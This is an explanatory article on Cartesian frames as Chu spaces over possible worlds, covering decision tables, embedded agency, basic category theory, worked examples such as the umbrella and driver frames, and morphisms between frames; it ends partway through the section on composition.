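# Cartesian frames as Chu spaces over a set of possible worlds

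## Background: agent and environment, possible worlds, and the category theory needed

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical description of a situation in which an agent has a choice. It consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for everything else (the environment), and a function that maps each pair of options, one from each set, to the possible world it produces. Scott Garrabrant introduced the idea in 2020 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Mathematicians and computer scientists had studied the same objects since 1979 under the name of Chu spaces, mostly for purposes unrelated to agents. Every theorem about Chu spaces is therefore also a theorem about choice situations, but whether it is meaningful there depends on what one takes the options and the worlds to be.

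### The decision table

Decision theorists commonly write a choice as a table. Each row is an act open to the agent, each column is a state of the world outside the agent's control, and each entry is the outcome of that act in that state. Johanna Thoma, introducing the subject, uses the example of deciding whether to live on a boat. The columns are "boat seaworthy" and "boat not seaworthy". Living on the boat leads to storm damage only if the boat is not seaworthy, and staying in the home town means life as usual in either case.

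*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from a harder case, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought to philosophers' attention in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets two boxes before a person. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the person would take both.

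| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with the million, and philosophers still disagree about the right choice. Part of the difficulty is that we can draw the table differently. If we label the columns "prediction correct" and "prediction mistaken", the first row stays the same and the second becomes $1,000 and $1,001,000. Now neither act is better in every column. Both tables have the same acts and the same four outcomes, but whoever draws the table has to decide what counts as a state.

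A Cartesian frame is a decision table with most of the restrictions removed, so it may have infinitely many rows or columns. Its entries are usually possible worlds, where a world is a complete way for things to go, typically a whole history. A property of the world, such as "woolly mammoths exist", is then the set of worlds in which it holds. The frame contains no probabilities, and no utilities unless one chooses them as the entries, because it describes only what an agent could do. Describing what the agent will do or ought to do requires adding something to the frame.

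### Agents that exchange actions and observations

Decision tables leave out time, which AI theorists usually want to model. The model that Garrabrant set out to replace, which Hutter (2003) calls the cybernetic agent model in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has the agent and environment interact in cycles. In cycle *k*, the agent produces an action by applying its policy *p* to the history so far. The environment then returns a perception, which a function *q* (or a probability distribution) determines from the same history and the new action. Each perception consists of an ordinary observation and a numerical reward, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can.

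In the deterministic case, Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machines are connected only by two shared tapes, one carrying actions and one carrying perceptions. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot reach.

AIXI is Hutter's theoretical agent for unknown environments. It considers every computable environment, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but Hutter offers it as a definition of what a perfectly intelligent agent would do, given unlimited computing power.

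This model already contains a table, though a reader could easily miss it. Hutter observes that each pair of a policy and a deterministic environment produces exactly one history. So let the policies be rows, the environments columns and the histories entries. Suppose that the agent presses a left or a right button once, and that the environment responds with a lamp:

| | Always on | Always off | On for left only | On for right only |
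|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | left, on | left, off | left, on | left, off |
| Press right | right, on | right, off | right, off | right, on |

With two cycles, a policy specifies a first press, and a second press for each state the lamp could be in after the first, so there are 8 policies. An environment specifies how the lamp responds to each first press (4 ways) and to each pair of presses (16 ways), so there are 64 environments. The table therefore has 512 cells, which contain 16 distinct histories.

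Hutter also notes the symmetry between *p* and *q*. He breaks it with the reward, reasoning that humans will ultimately be the environment and will want to dictate what is good. A Cartesian frame has no reward, so the symmetry remains.

### The embedded-agency complaint

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object to this model by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat the whole game as a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of what she is trying to influence, so she has no such function. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, which Demski and Garrabrant call "dualistic". An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and modify herself,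 and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

Some of the resulting difficulties concern choice. Suppose Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take a $5 bill and leave a $10 bill. To calculate the expected value of taking the $10 by ordinary conditional probability, she has to divide by the probability that she takes it, which is zero. Other difficulties concern the boundary between Emmy and her environment. If a second robot is running her source code and has had the same experiences, whether she controls one robot or two depends on where one draws that boundary. The cybernetic model can't address this question because it takes the agent and the environment as given and derives the history from them.

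Hutter himself has since accepted the description. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI "a Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. They examine the most direct repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions with the same universal distribution it uses for its perceptions. For some sequences of actions, the repaired agent fails to learn even an environment that only echoes each action back. An adversary picks these actions and the agent might never take them, so this worst-case result does not show that the repair fails in practice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates a related problem. AIXI considers only environments of a certain computable kind. AIXI itself is not of that kind, so it cannot consider an environment that contains a second AIXI.

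Cartesian frames address the boundary between agent and environment. They don't help with the problems above, because a frame includes no computation or learning. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the opening post of his series, Garrabrant criticizes traditional models for treating agent and environment as primitives with a simple, stable input-output relation, and for relying on a single way of dividing the world into variables. He instead starts with the set of possible worlds and then adds the division into agent and environment. The same set of worlds can have many frames, such as one for a football team and another for its goalkeeper, and none of them has to be the true one, which is why they are called "frames". They are called "Cartesian" because agent and environment are still as sharply separated within any single frame as they are in traditional models.

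This is a more modest repair than the complaint might suggest. Emmy had no function from her choices to outcomes, and a Cartesian frame is such a function. Garrabrant says openly that he takes the agent's freedom to choose among its options as the basic building block, so the $5 and $10 puzzle remains unsolved. Cartesian frames do make the dualistic picture one description among several, and we can then ask how these descriptions are related.

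Garrabrant published the theory as twelve posts on the AI Alignment Forum between 22 October and 11 November 2020. A paper written with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild of the University of California, Irvine, followed in September 2021. The paper is aimed at philosophers and presents only part of the theory, with tables in the main text and most of the category theory in an appendix.

### The vocabulary of category theory

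Category theory studies mathematical objects through the maps between them. All the examples below use three small sets: People = {Ana, Ben}, Cities = {Lyon, Paris, Turin} and Countries = {France, Italy}. The function *home* sends Ana to Lyon and Ben to Turin. The function *country* sends Lyon and Paris to France and Turin to Italy.

A *category* consists of objects, arrows between objects, a rule for joining arrows end to end, and for each object an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is joined to unchanged. In the category Set, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions.

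An *arrow*, or morphism, has a source object and a target object. The function *home*: People → Cities is an arrow in Set, and so are the eight other functions from People to Cities. Arrows in other categories need not be single functions. For example, an arrow between two Cartesian frames is a pair of functions.

*Composition* combines an arrow *f* from X to Y with an arrow *g* from Y to Z into an arrow *g* ∘ *f* from X to Z, read "*g* after *f*". The composite *country* ∘ *home* sends Ana to France and Ben to Italy. In a chain of three or more arrows, the result must not depend on which adjacent arrows are composed first.

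The *identity* on an object is the arrow that leaves unchanged any arrow it is composed with. The identity on People sends Ana to Ana and Ben to Ben, so following it with *home* gives *home*.

An *isomorphism* is an arrow with an inverse, meaning an arrow that gives an identity when composed with it in either order. In Set the isomorphisms are the one-to-one correspondences. The composite *country* ∘ *home* is an isomorphism, since it pairs Ana with France and Ben with Italy. The function *country* is not, because it sends both Lyon and Paris to France, and no function can send France back to both.

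The *opposite category* has the same objects with every arrow reversed. In the opposite of Set, *country* counts as an arrow from Countries to Cities, but it is still the function that sends each city to its country. A function from countries to cities would have to give France a single value, and *country* pairs France with two cities. Opposite categories are useful when some maps naturally run backwards.

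A *functor* from one category to another sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves sources, targets, composition and identities. One functor from Set to itself sends each set to the set of ordered pairs of its elements, and sends the function *home* to the function that takes a pair of people to the pair of their homes.

Some functors reverse the direction of morphisms. Suppose we colour every city red or blue. Giving each person the colour of their home city then turns a colouring of the cities into a colouring of the people. So the function *home*, from people to cities, gives a function in the other direction, from the 8 colourings of the three cities to the 4 colourings of the two people. Sending each set to its set of colourings is therefore a functor from Set to the *opposite* of Set. Swapping the agent and the environment of a Cartesian frame is also a functor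 that reverses morphisms.

An *initial object* has exactly one arrow to every object, and a *terminal object* has exactly one arrow from every object. In Set, the empty set is initial because there is exactly one function from it to any set, as it has no elements to assign. Any one-element set is terminal because a function into it must send everything to the single element. The sets {Ana} and {Ben} are different terminal objects, but they are isomorphic, so category theorists generally say "the" terminal object.

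### Currying

The theory of frames often uses currying, an operation on functions named after the logician Haskell Curry. Let *f* be a function that takes an act and a state and returns an outcome. Currying turns *f* into a function that takes only the act and returns a function from states to outcomes. In symbols, a function A × E → W becomes a function A → (E → W), where (E → W) is the set of all functions from E to W. This loses no information, because one can always recover *f* from the result.

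In the Newcomb table, currying turns each act into its row, a function from states to outcomes. For example, "take the opaque box only" becomes the function that sends "full" to $1,000,000 and "empty" to $0. Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory starts with acts as functions from states to outcomes, although he called the outcomes "consequences", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. Currying in the other argument turns each state into its column, a function from acts to outcomes.

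The arguments of a three-argument function can be grouped in different ways. Suppose two teammates choose from sets P and Q, the weather comes from a set E, and a function P × Q × E → W gives the resulting world. Written as P × Q → (E → W), the function describes a team facing the weather. Written as P → (Q × E → W), it describes the first player facing an environment that includes both the weather and the second player. Regrouping moves the boundary between agent and environment, but each combination of choices and weather still leads to the same world as before. Garrabrant and colleagues build their account of agents within agents on regroupings of this sort.

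## The frame: agent options, environment options and the evaluation map

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function from A × E to W, called the evaluation map. We write *a* · *e* for the world that the options *a* and *e* produce. Either set of options may be empty.

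When both sets are finite, we can write the frame as a matrix:

| | *e*₁ | *e*₂ | *e*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *w*₃ |
| *a*₂ | *w*₄ | *w*₅ | *w*₆ |
| *a*₃ | *w*₇ | *w*₈ | *w*₉ |

In this frame, *a*₃ · *e*₁ = *w*₇.

The definition requires every agent option to combine with every environment option, and each combination to give exactly one world. Any randomness therefore has to be part of the environment option. If a coin lands after the agent has acted, each environment option includes how the coin would land. The definition also means that no agent option can make an environment option unavailable.

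Newcomb's problem shows why the choice of W matters. Suppose the predictor is infallible, and W contains only two worlds: one in which the person takes only the opaque box and finds it full, and one in which she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. "Full" and "empty" can't be the columns of a frame over this W, because the cell for taking both boxes when the opaque box is full would need a world that W doesn't contain. If the rows are the two acts, every column has to be the same, and the person's choice determines what is in the box. Someone who thinks the contents were fixed beforehand will want to add the missing worlds to W. The definition of a Cartesian frame allows either choice of W, so the dispute has to be settled before constructing the frame.

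### The umbrella example

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* illustrates the definition with an agent who chooses whether to carry an umbrella. The weather is either rain or sun, and she chooses without knowing which. The four possible worlds are *ur* (umbrella and rain), *us* (umbrella and sun), *nr* (no umbrella and rain) and *ns* (no umbrella and sun).

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
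| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |

Now let her look out of the window before she decides. She needs an answer for rain and an answer for sun, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |
| Umbrella only in rain | *ur* | *ns* |
| Umbrella only in sun | *nr* | *us* |

W and E are the same as before. A frame doesn't represent observations directly, so her looking out of the window appears only as two extra rows. Garrabrant defines observation in terms of the agent's options. For a set of worlds S, such as the worlds with rain, an agent can observe whether the world is in S if, for any two of its options *a*₀ and *a*₁, it also has an option that gives the same world as *a*₀ whenever the result is in S and the same world as *a*₁ whenever it isn't. With four options, she meets this condition for rain. For instance, "umbrella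 only in rain" gives the same world as "umbrella" when it rains and the same world as "no umbrella" when it doesn't. With two options, she doesn't meet it, because no row contains both *ur* and *ns*.

This notion of observing is weaker than the everyday one, because it requires only that she can make the outcome depend on the weather in any way she likes. Suppose she never finds out about the weather, but leaves a note telling an assistant when to pack the umbrella. She can write four different notes, and they lead to the same worlds as the four options above, so the frame is the same and she still counts as observing the weather.

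We can treat "umbrella" and "no umbrella" as the basic options and build the other two from them as policies, or we can start with "match the weather" and "go against the weather". In the second case, always carrying an umbrella is the more complicated policy of matching the weather if it rains and going against it if the sun shines. The matrix contains the same four rows either way, and Garrabrant considers it a merit of frames that neither pair is treated as more basic.

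The last version adds the possibility that a meteor hits the earth before she is born, which introduces one new environment option and one new world, *m*.

| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* | *m* |
| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* | *m* |
| Umbrella only in rain | *ur* | *ns* | *m* |
| Umbrella only in sun | *nr* | *us* | *m* |

She can no longer guarantee that she carries an umbrella, only that she carries one unless there is a meteor. She also counts as able to observe whether the meteor strikes, even though she never exists if it does. All the rows have the same entry in the meteor column, so every option matches every other there, and the condition for observing holds trivially. Garrabrant calls this feature odd.

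### What the parts stand for

The rows can't be actions, because in the meteor column the agent was never born and so doesn't pick up an umbrella. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes the elements of A as "possible ways the agent can choose to be", rather than as actions or outputs. A represents the agent before it chooses, and a single element *a* represents the agent once it has chosen. An option can be a complete policy, such as a plan for a game of chess that includes a reply to everything the opponent might do, even though most of those replies are never used.

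One advantage of this is that we don't have to decide where an agent's output ends and its consequences begin. When someone speaks, her output could be the movements of her mouth or the words people hear. A frame only has to specify correctly which worlds her options lead to.

Garrabrant and colleagues connect options to Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The fit isn't exact. A proposition is a set of worlds, while an option is a row, and two different rows can contain the same set. Take a game in which two players each show a coin, and the agent wins if the coins match. If W records only who wins, the frame looks like this:

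| | Other shows heads | Other shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Show heads | win | lose |
| Show tails | lose | win |

Both rows contain both worlds, so the only proposition that either option makes true is the trivial one that she wins or loses. The options still differ because they lead to a win in different columns.

The environment covers everything outside the agent, including other agents. Garrabrant suggests that we can also read E as the agent's uncertainty about what the world is as a function of its behaviour. Currying makes this precise by turning each environment option into a hypothesis about what would happen for each thing the agent might do. "Rain" is the hypothesis that carrying the umbrella leads to *ur* and leaving it leads to *nr*. Unlike a world such as *ur*, the environment option "rain" leaves open whether she has her umbrella.

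Worlds are usually whole histories, but the mathematics lets W be any set. Garrabrant and colleagues sometimes use numbers, as in their example of a driver choosing a route, where the entries measure how much she likes each outcome:

| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

We can think of the number 5 as a possible world only loosely, as a very coarse description that covers all the histories she likes to that degree.

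### Repeated worlds and rival frames

The image of a frame is the set of worlds that appear in its matrix, which means every *w* in W such that *a* · *e* = *w* for some *a* in A and some *e* in E. In all three umbrella frames, the image is the whole of W. If we kept the original two-by-two matrix but included *m* in W, the image would be smaller than W. The meteor world would be possible, but no combination of the agent's choice and the weather would produce it. Any property shared by every world in the image is inevitable within that frame.

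A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The evaluation map of the two-option umbrella frame is injective, since its four cells contain four different worlds, so the world determines which option each side took. Evaluation maps needn't be injective. The four-option frame has eight cells but only four worlds, each of which appears twice. If the actual world is *ur*, the agent may have taken "umbrella" or "umbrella only in rain", and we can't tell which from the world alone.

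That depends on how much detail a world includes, though. A complete physical history would include what went on in her head as she looked out of the window, which would presumably differ between the two options, so the entries *ur* would split into two. Repeated entries are therefore often a sign that W leaves something out. This is normal, since nobody could write down a W that left nothing out.

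Garrabrant links the name "frame" to linear algebra, where a basis is a set of vectors from which we can build every other vector in exactly one way. A frame may contain redundant vectors, so there can be several ways to build the same one. Similarly, several pairs of options in a Cartesian frame may produce the same world. He adds that this is only an analogy.

The same W also has many frames. If W has four worlds and the agent and environment each have two labelled options, any world can go in each of the four cells, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible matrices. Four of these have the same world in every cell, 84 use exactly two worlds, 144 use three, and 24 use all four. With four agent options and two environment options, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 matrices.

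The 24 matrices that use every umbrella world are the easiest to interpret. If we ignore the order of the rows and the order of the columns, only six remain. Three yes-or-no questions divide the four worlds evenly: whether she has an umbrella, whether it rains, and whether her umbrella matches the weather. In each of the six frames, the agent settles one of these questions, the environment settles another, and the answer to the remaining question follows. The original frame has the agent settle the umbrella and the environment settle the weather. Swapping agent and environment gives a frame for something that controls the weather but not the umbrella. And in the following frame, the agent settles whether the umbrella matches:

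| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Match the weather | *ur* | *ns* |
| Go against the weather | *nr* | *us* |

This could describe someone who always checks the weather and then either acts to suit it or does the opposite. To prefer one of the six frames over the others, we need to know something about people and weather that isn't in the set of worlds W.

### The smallest frames

Garrabrant gives names to a few frames in which one side has at most one option. In the table, S is any subset of W.

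| Frame | Agent options | Environment options | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | none | none | no agent and no environment |
| 0 | none | one | an agent with no options left |
| ⊤ | one | none | an agent with no environment to face |
| 1_S | one | one for each world in S | a bystander who watches which world in S comes about |
| ⊥_S | one for each world in S | one | an agent who picks any world in S |

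The evaluation map returns the world that labels the column in 1_S and the row in ⊥_S. We drop the subscript when S = W. For the umbrella worlds, 1 is a single row containing *ur*, *us*, *nr* and *ns*, and ⊥ is a single column containing the same four. We can think of this ⊥ as the agent and the weather acting together as one agent, with nothing outside it that affects the outcome.

When S leaves out some possible worlds, 1_S is a bystander whom the environment has promised that the world will be in S, and ⊥_S is an all-powerful agent who has committed to staying in S. If S contains just one world, the two frames have the same one-cell matrix, so it makes no difference whether the agent is powerless or all-powerful. If S is empty, ⊥_S becomes 0, because the agent has committed to something impossible and has no options left. 1_S becomes ⊤.

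Frames with an empty side behave strangely. In ⊤, the agent's one option guarantees both that it rains and that it doesn't, because there is no environment option in which either guarantee could fail. In 0, the agent can't guarantee anything because it has no options. Neither frame is very useful as a model of a decision, but the category of frames needs them because 0 is its initial object and ⊤ is its terminal object.

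Garrabrant calls the agent of 1 powerless but all-knowing. It has only one option, which trivially copies itself in every case, so the agent can observe everything. The agent of ⊥ is in the opposite position. Suppose it could observe whether it has an umbrella, and let *a*₀ be an option without an umbrella and *a*₁ an option with one. Then some option would have to copy *a*₀ if the result includes an umbrella, and *a*₁ if it doesn't. If the result includes an umbrella, it has to equal the result of *a*₀, which doesn't include one. If it doesn't include an umbrella, it has to equal the result of *a*₁, which does. So there is no such option.

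The argument shows that in any frame with at least one environment option, an agent can't observe a fact that it can both make true and make false. An all-powerful agent is therefore blind, but only in a limited sense. Observing a fact here just means being able to make one's choice depend on it, which an agent can't do if its choice will settle the fact.

### What the triple leaves out

Without probabilities, we can't say that the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. In the driver's frame, for example, the seaside road has the higher expected value exactly when sun is more than twice as likely as rain, and the matrix doesn't include those probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding a probability measure over environments as future work. They expect utility to be easier to add, since we can already replace each world with a number.

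Time is missing too, although the worlds may be histories that last for years. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* has the proposer offer either 6 or 3 out of 12. With the responder as the agent and the responder's payoff second in each cell, the game becomes this frame:

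| | Offer 6 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| Accept only 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Accept only 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| Reject either | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The proposer moves first, but the frame doesn't include the order of moves. Even without labels, the rows give a clue to the order, because they contain every combination of a result for one column with a result for the other, as we'd expect if the responder heard the offer before replying. This isn't proof, as the case of the umbrella and the note shows. Garrabrant describes much of his project as an attempt to recover facts about timing and information from patterns like this. A first hint of an order is the result that an agent can't observe what it controls, which suggests that whatever an agent can observe comes before whatever it can still affect.

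Finally, even if we know that the umbrella's owner hates carrying things and never will, her frame stays the same.

### Free choice in a determined world

All of this assumes that the agent could choose any row. If the laws of nature and the state of the world long ago determine everything that happens, then they determine whether she takes her umbrella, and only one cell of the matrix describes something that was ever going to happen. This raises the question of how her choice could be free.

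We can write down a frame even if the world is deterministic. Let A be the set of physical states that her body could have been in at dawn, let E be the set of states that everything else could have been in, and let W be the set of histories that would follow. If the laws are deterministic, each pair of states leads to exactly one history, so the laws define an evaluation map. But calling the elements of A options is a problem, because she didn't pick the state of her body at dawn, and we could build a frame for a rock in the same way.

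Rohin Shah, who summarized the series in his Alignment Newsletter, grants that frames don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. He says a frame models what agency looks like "from the inside", and is the appropriate tool if one is already treating some part of the world as able to make choices. From the inside, the umbrella's owner has two courses of action to consider because she hasn't decided yet, even if a well-informed physicist could predict her decision. Jeffrey's definition of an act is also compatible with determinism. It requires that she would make the proposition true if she pleased, but doesn't restrict what causes her to be pleased.

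I think most determinists could live with this answer, but it gives up a good deal.

 The answer is conditional: it tells us how to describe something that makes choices, and it doesn't tell us which things do. Shah brings this out with a deliberately unnatural frame in which the agent is the atmosphere. It "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets in its environment either melt or don't:

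| | Ice sheets melt | Ice sheets don't melt |
|---|---|---|
| Trap sunlight | hot | neutral |
| Don't trap sunlight | neutral | cool |

He says we shouldn't model the atmosphere as an agent, and surely he's right, but the matrix satisfies the definition as well as any other. For the same reason, he warns readers not to expect the theory to provide a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

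The umbrella's owner may also be wrong about her options. She may believe that the row "no umbrella" leads to a wet walk home when a friend would have given her a lift. If her frame describes what she believes, its entries can be false. If it describes what would really have happened, we need an account of what makes such claims true in a world where she was always going to take the umbrella. The definition of the evaluation map presupposes these outcomes and does not explain what makes them correct.

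An agent doesn't always see its options as open. Emmy is certain that she will take the $5 bill, so she can't regard taking the $10 bill as something she might still do. We can still write a frame with a row for taking the $10 bill, but that row doesn't represent an option she sees as open.

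## Morphisms: maps that run in opposite directions

Garrabrant and colleagues continue the story of the driver who was choosing between the seaside road and the highway. She now discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather. She likes driving on it to degree 6.

| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
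| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

We call this the three-road frame, and the same frame without its last row the two-road frame. The three-road frame is the two-road frame with one option added. Most pairs of frames have no such simple relation, so we need a definition that covers them too.

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be two frames over the same set of worlds W, where ⋆ is simply D's evaluation map. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, *g*: A → B and *h*: F → E, such that for every *a* in A and every *f* in F,

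*g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* = *a* · *h*(*f*).

The function *g* runs forwards, from C's agent options to D's. The function *h* runs backwards, from D's environment options to C's.

### Why one function runs backwards

Suppose C's agent replaces D's agent. She still chooses from A, but her environment now chooses from F. If she picks *a* and the environment picks *f*, neither matrix has a cell for the pair. We can translate her option into an option of D's agent, *g*(*a*), and look up the result in D's matrix, or we can translate the environment's option into an option of C's environment, *h*(*f*), and look up the result in C's matrix. The condition requires both methods to give the same world.

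If *h* ran from E to F, it would translate the environment options she had before, but it might miss some that she faces now. Suppose we add a column to the two-road frame for snow, which blocks both roads and gives her 0. Forward functions could match each road and each of the three old weathers with itself, and all the matched entries would agree. But nothing would be matched with snow, the one thing that makes the new frame worse for her. A backward *h* has to translate snow into a weather in which both roads already gave 0. No such weather exists, so there is no morphism from the two-road frame to the frame with snow.

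A morphism also runs in the other direction, from the frame with snow to the two-road frame. It keeps both roads as they are, and its *h* sends rainy, cloudy and sunny to themselves. So adding a row to a frame gives a morphism from the old frame to the new one, and so does deleting a column.

### All the driver's morphisms

There are two morphisms from the two-road frame to the three-road frame. The 3² = 9 candidates for *g* and 3³ = 27 candidates for *h* make 243 pairs, of which only two satisfy all six required equations.

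To find them, we first rule out any *g* that sends either road to the country road. The left side of the condition would then be 6, but the right side is always an entry of the two-road frame, which contains no 6.

Suppose that *g* sends the seaside road to itself. The left side is then 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun. On the right, the seaside road gives 1 only in rain, 5 only under cloud and 7 only in sun, so *h* has to send each weather to itself. The highway gives 5 in all three, and no other road does, so *g* has to send the highway to itself. This is the inclusion, the morphism that Garrabrant and colleagues intend.

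Suppose instead that *g* sends the seaside road to the highway. The left side is now 5 in every weather. The seaside road gives 5 only under cloud, so *h* must send every weather to "cloudy". The highway also gives 5 under cloud, so *g* must again send the highway to the highway. We can call this the all-cloudy morphism. It satisfies all six equations.

There are no morphisms from the three-road frame to the two-road frame. Such a morphism would have to send the country road to a road that sometimes gives 6, and the two-road frame has no such road.

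### Morphisms as interfaces

In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a post from the 2020 series, Garrabrant describes a frame as a first-person perspective and a morphism as an interface that lets the agent of one frame play the game of another. This combined game is itself a frame, with agent options A and environment options F. Its entry for *a* and *f* is the world given by both sides of the condition.

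For the inclusion, the combined game is a copy of the two-road frame. The all-cloudy morphism gives a 2 × 3 matrix with 5 in every cell. Suppose it's sunny and the two-road driver chooses the seaside road. The interface reports cloud to her and puts the car on the highway. She gets 5, which is the value of a cloudy seaside drive in the two-road matrix and of a sunny highway drive in the three-road matrix.

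A real driver would notice the missing sea. The deception works only because each "world" here is a number for how much she liked the drive. If we also recorded which road she saw, the 5 for the seaside road and the 5 for the highway would be different worlds, and the inclusion would be the only morphism left.

The combined game also lets us split any morphism into two steps. The first goes from C to the combined game, using *h* to change only the environment, and the second goes from there to D, using *g* to change only the agent.

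### Is the second agent at least as strong?

Garrabrant also interprets a morphism from C to D as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. This is clearest when *g* and *h* never map two options to the same one. We can then treat A as a subset of B and F as a subset of E, so D's agent has all the options C's agent has, and perhaps more, and faces no additional environment options.

His example is a student who has a test tomorrow. If she doesn't study, she gets a C+ whatever happens. If she stays up late to study, her grade depends on whether she oversleeps and, if she doesn't, on whether her teacher is typical or unusually demanding. Yesterday she could also have planned to copy someone's answers for a guaranteed A+, but she decided not to. Today's frame is yesterday's with that row deleted, so there is a morphism from today's frame to yesterday's. If she now learns that the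 teacher is demanding, she can delete the column for a typical teacher, and there is also a morphism from today's frame to the resulting frame. There is no morphism in either direction between yesterday's frame and the one with the deleted column, so we can't rank them.

If *g* or *h* merges options, Garrabrant suggests duplicating rows of D or columns of C until neither map has to. He also describes a morphism as instructions for stealing a strategy. D's agent asks what C's agent would do, gets the answer *a*, and plays *g*(*a*). Against any *f*, this produces the world that *a* would have produced against *h*(*f*). This seems to imply that D's agent can do whatever C's agent can.

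The all-cloudy morphism is a good test of that conclusion, but the inclusion complicates it, because the three-road driver still has both of the old roads. If the seaside road and the country road close, the result is a highway-only frame with the single row 5, 5, 5. The two-road frame still has a morphism to this frame, which sends both roads to the highway and every weather to "cloudy", as before. On Garrabrant's reading, the highway-only driver is therefore at least as strong as the two-road driver, even though the two-road driver can sometimes get 7 and the highway-only driver never can.

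The morphism ensures that D's agent can guarantee whatever C's agent can, because every world in the row of *g*(*a*) also appears in the row of *a*. Taking the seaside road guarantees only that the result will be 1, 5 or 7, and taking the highway guarantees that too. But the highway-only driver can't make the result depend on the weather the way it does on the seaside road.

Garrabrant defends the word "stronger" by appealing to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If an opponent chose the weather to spite the driver, she would have to take the highway and would get 5 whether or not the seaside road was open. Ordinary weather isn't chosen to spite her, so losing the seaside road lowers her average payoff whenever sun is more than twice as likely as rain.

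There is also a morphism back from the highway-only frame to the two-road frame, since the highway is still there. Each driver is therefore "at least as strong" as the other. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* contains a similar case, in which an agent and its environment can shake hands only if both offer to:

| | Offers | Doesn't offer |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | handshake | no handshake |
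| Don't offer | no handshake | no handshake |

There are morphisms in both directions between this frame and a frame with just one cell, "no handshake". If the environment promises not to offer, the larger frame reduces to the one-cell frame, and the agent becomes stronger in that the environment can do less to it. If the agent instead commits to not offering, the result is the same frame, but the agent becomes weaker in that it has fewer options. Garrabrant concludes that his slogan conflates two notions of strength, having more options and facing fewer environments, which usually agree but conflict here.

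Both of these examples depend on repeated worlds. If no column of C contains the same world twice, and F isn't empty, then *g* sends different options to different options. If it sent *a* and *a*′ to the same option, they would give the same world in the column *h*(*f*) for any *f* in F, so they would be equal. D's agent then has a separate counterpart for every option in A, and the slogan is much safer.

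The slogan also leaves out preferences. A driver who always gets 6 is better off than one who always gets 5, but there is no morphism between their frames in either direction, because 5 and 6 are different worlds. A morphism also doesn't show which frame is bigger. In a comment on a later post, Garrabrant explains how to build frames of any size, with no repeated rows or columns, that all have a morphism to the same small frame. He duplicates some of the small frame's rows, then adds columns in which the duplicates differ. The agent gains many options but still counts as no stronger than the original, because each new column is another possible environment it has to face.

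Two large frames picked at random will usually have no morphism between them. If each has ten rows and ten columns, a pair of functions must satisfy 100 equations to be a morphism, and there are 10²⁰ pairs to try. Checking a proposed morphism is easy, since one only has to compare the entries, but finding out whether one exists is difficult. Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method and conjectures that the problem is NP-complete, which would put it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

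### Composition and identity

Suppose that (*g*₀, *h*₀) is a morphism from C to D, and that (*g*₁, *h*₁) is a morphism from D to a third frame K = (P, Q, •). To compose them, we compose the forward functions in one order and the backward functions in the other:

(*g*₁, *h*₁) ∘ (*g*₀, *h*₀) = (*g*₁ ∘ *g*₀, *h*₀ ∘ *h*₁).

An agent option travels from A to B and on to P. An environment option starts in Q and travels through F to E. For the result to be a morphism, it has to satisfy the condition for every *a* in A and every *q* in Q. It does:

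*a* · *h*₀(*h*₁(*q*)) = *g*₀(*a*) ⋆ *h*₁(*q*) = *g*₁(*g*₀(*a*)) • *q*.

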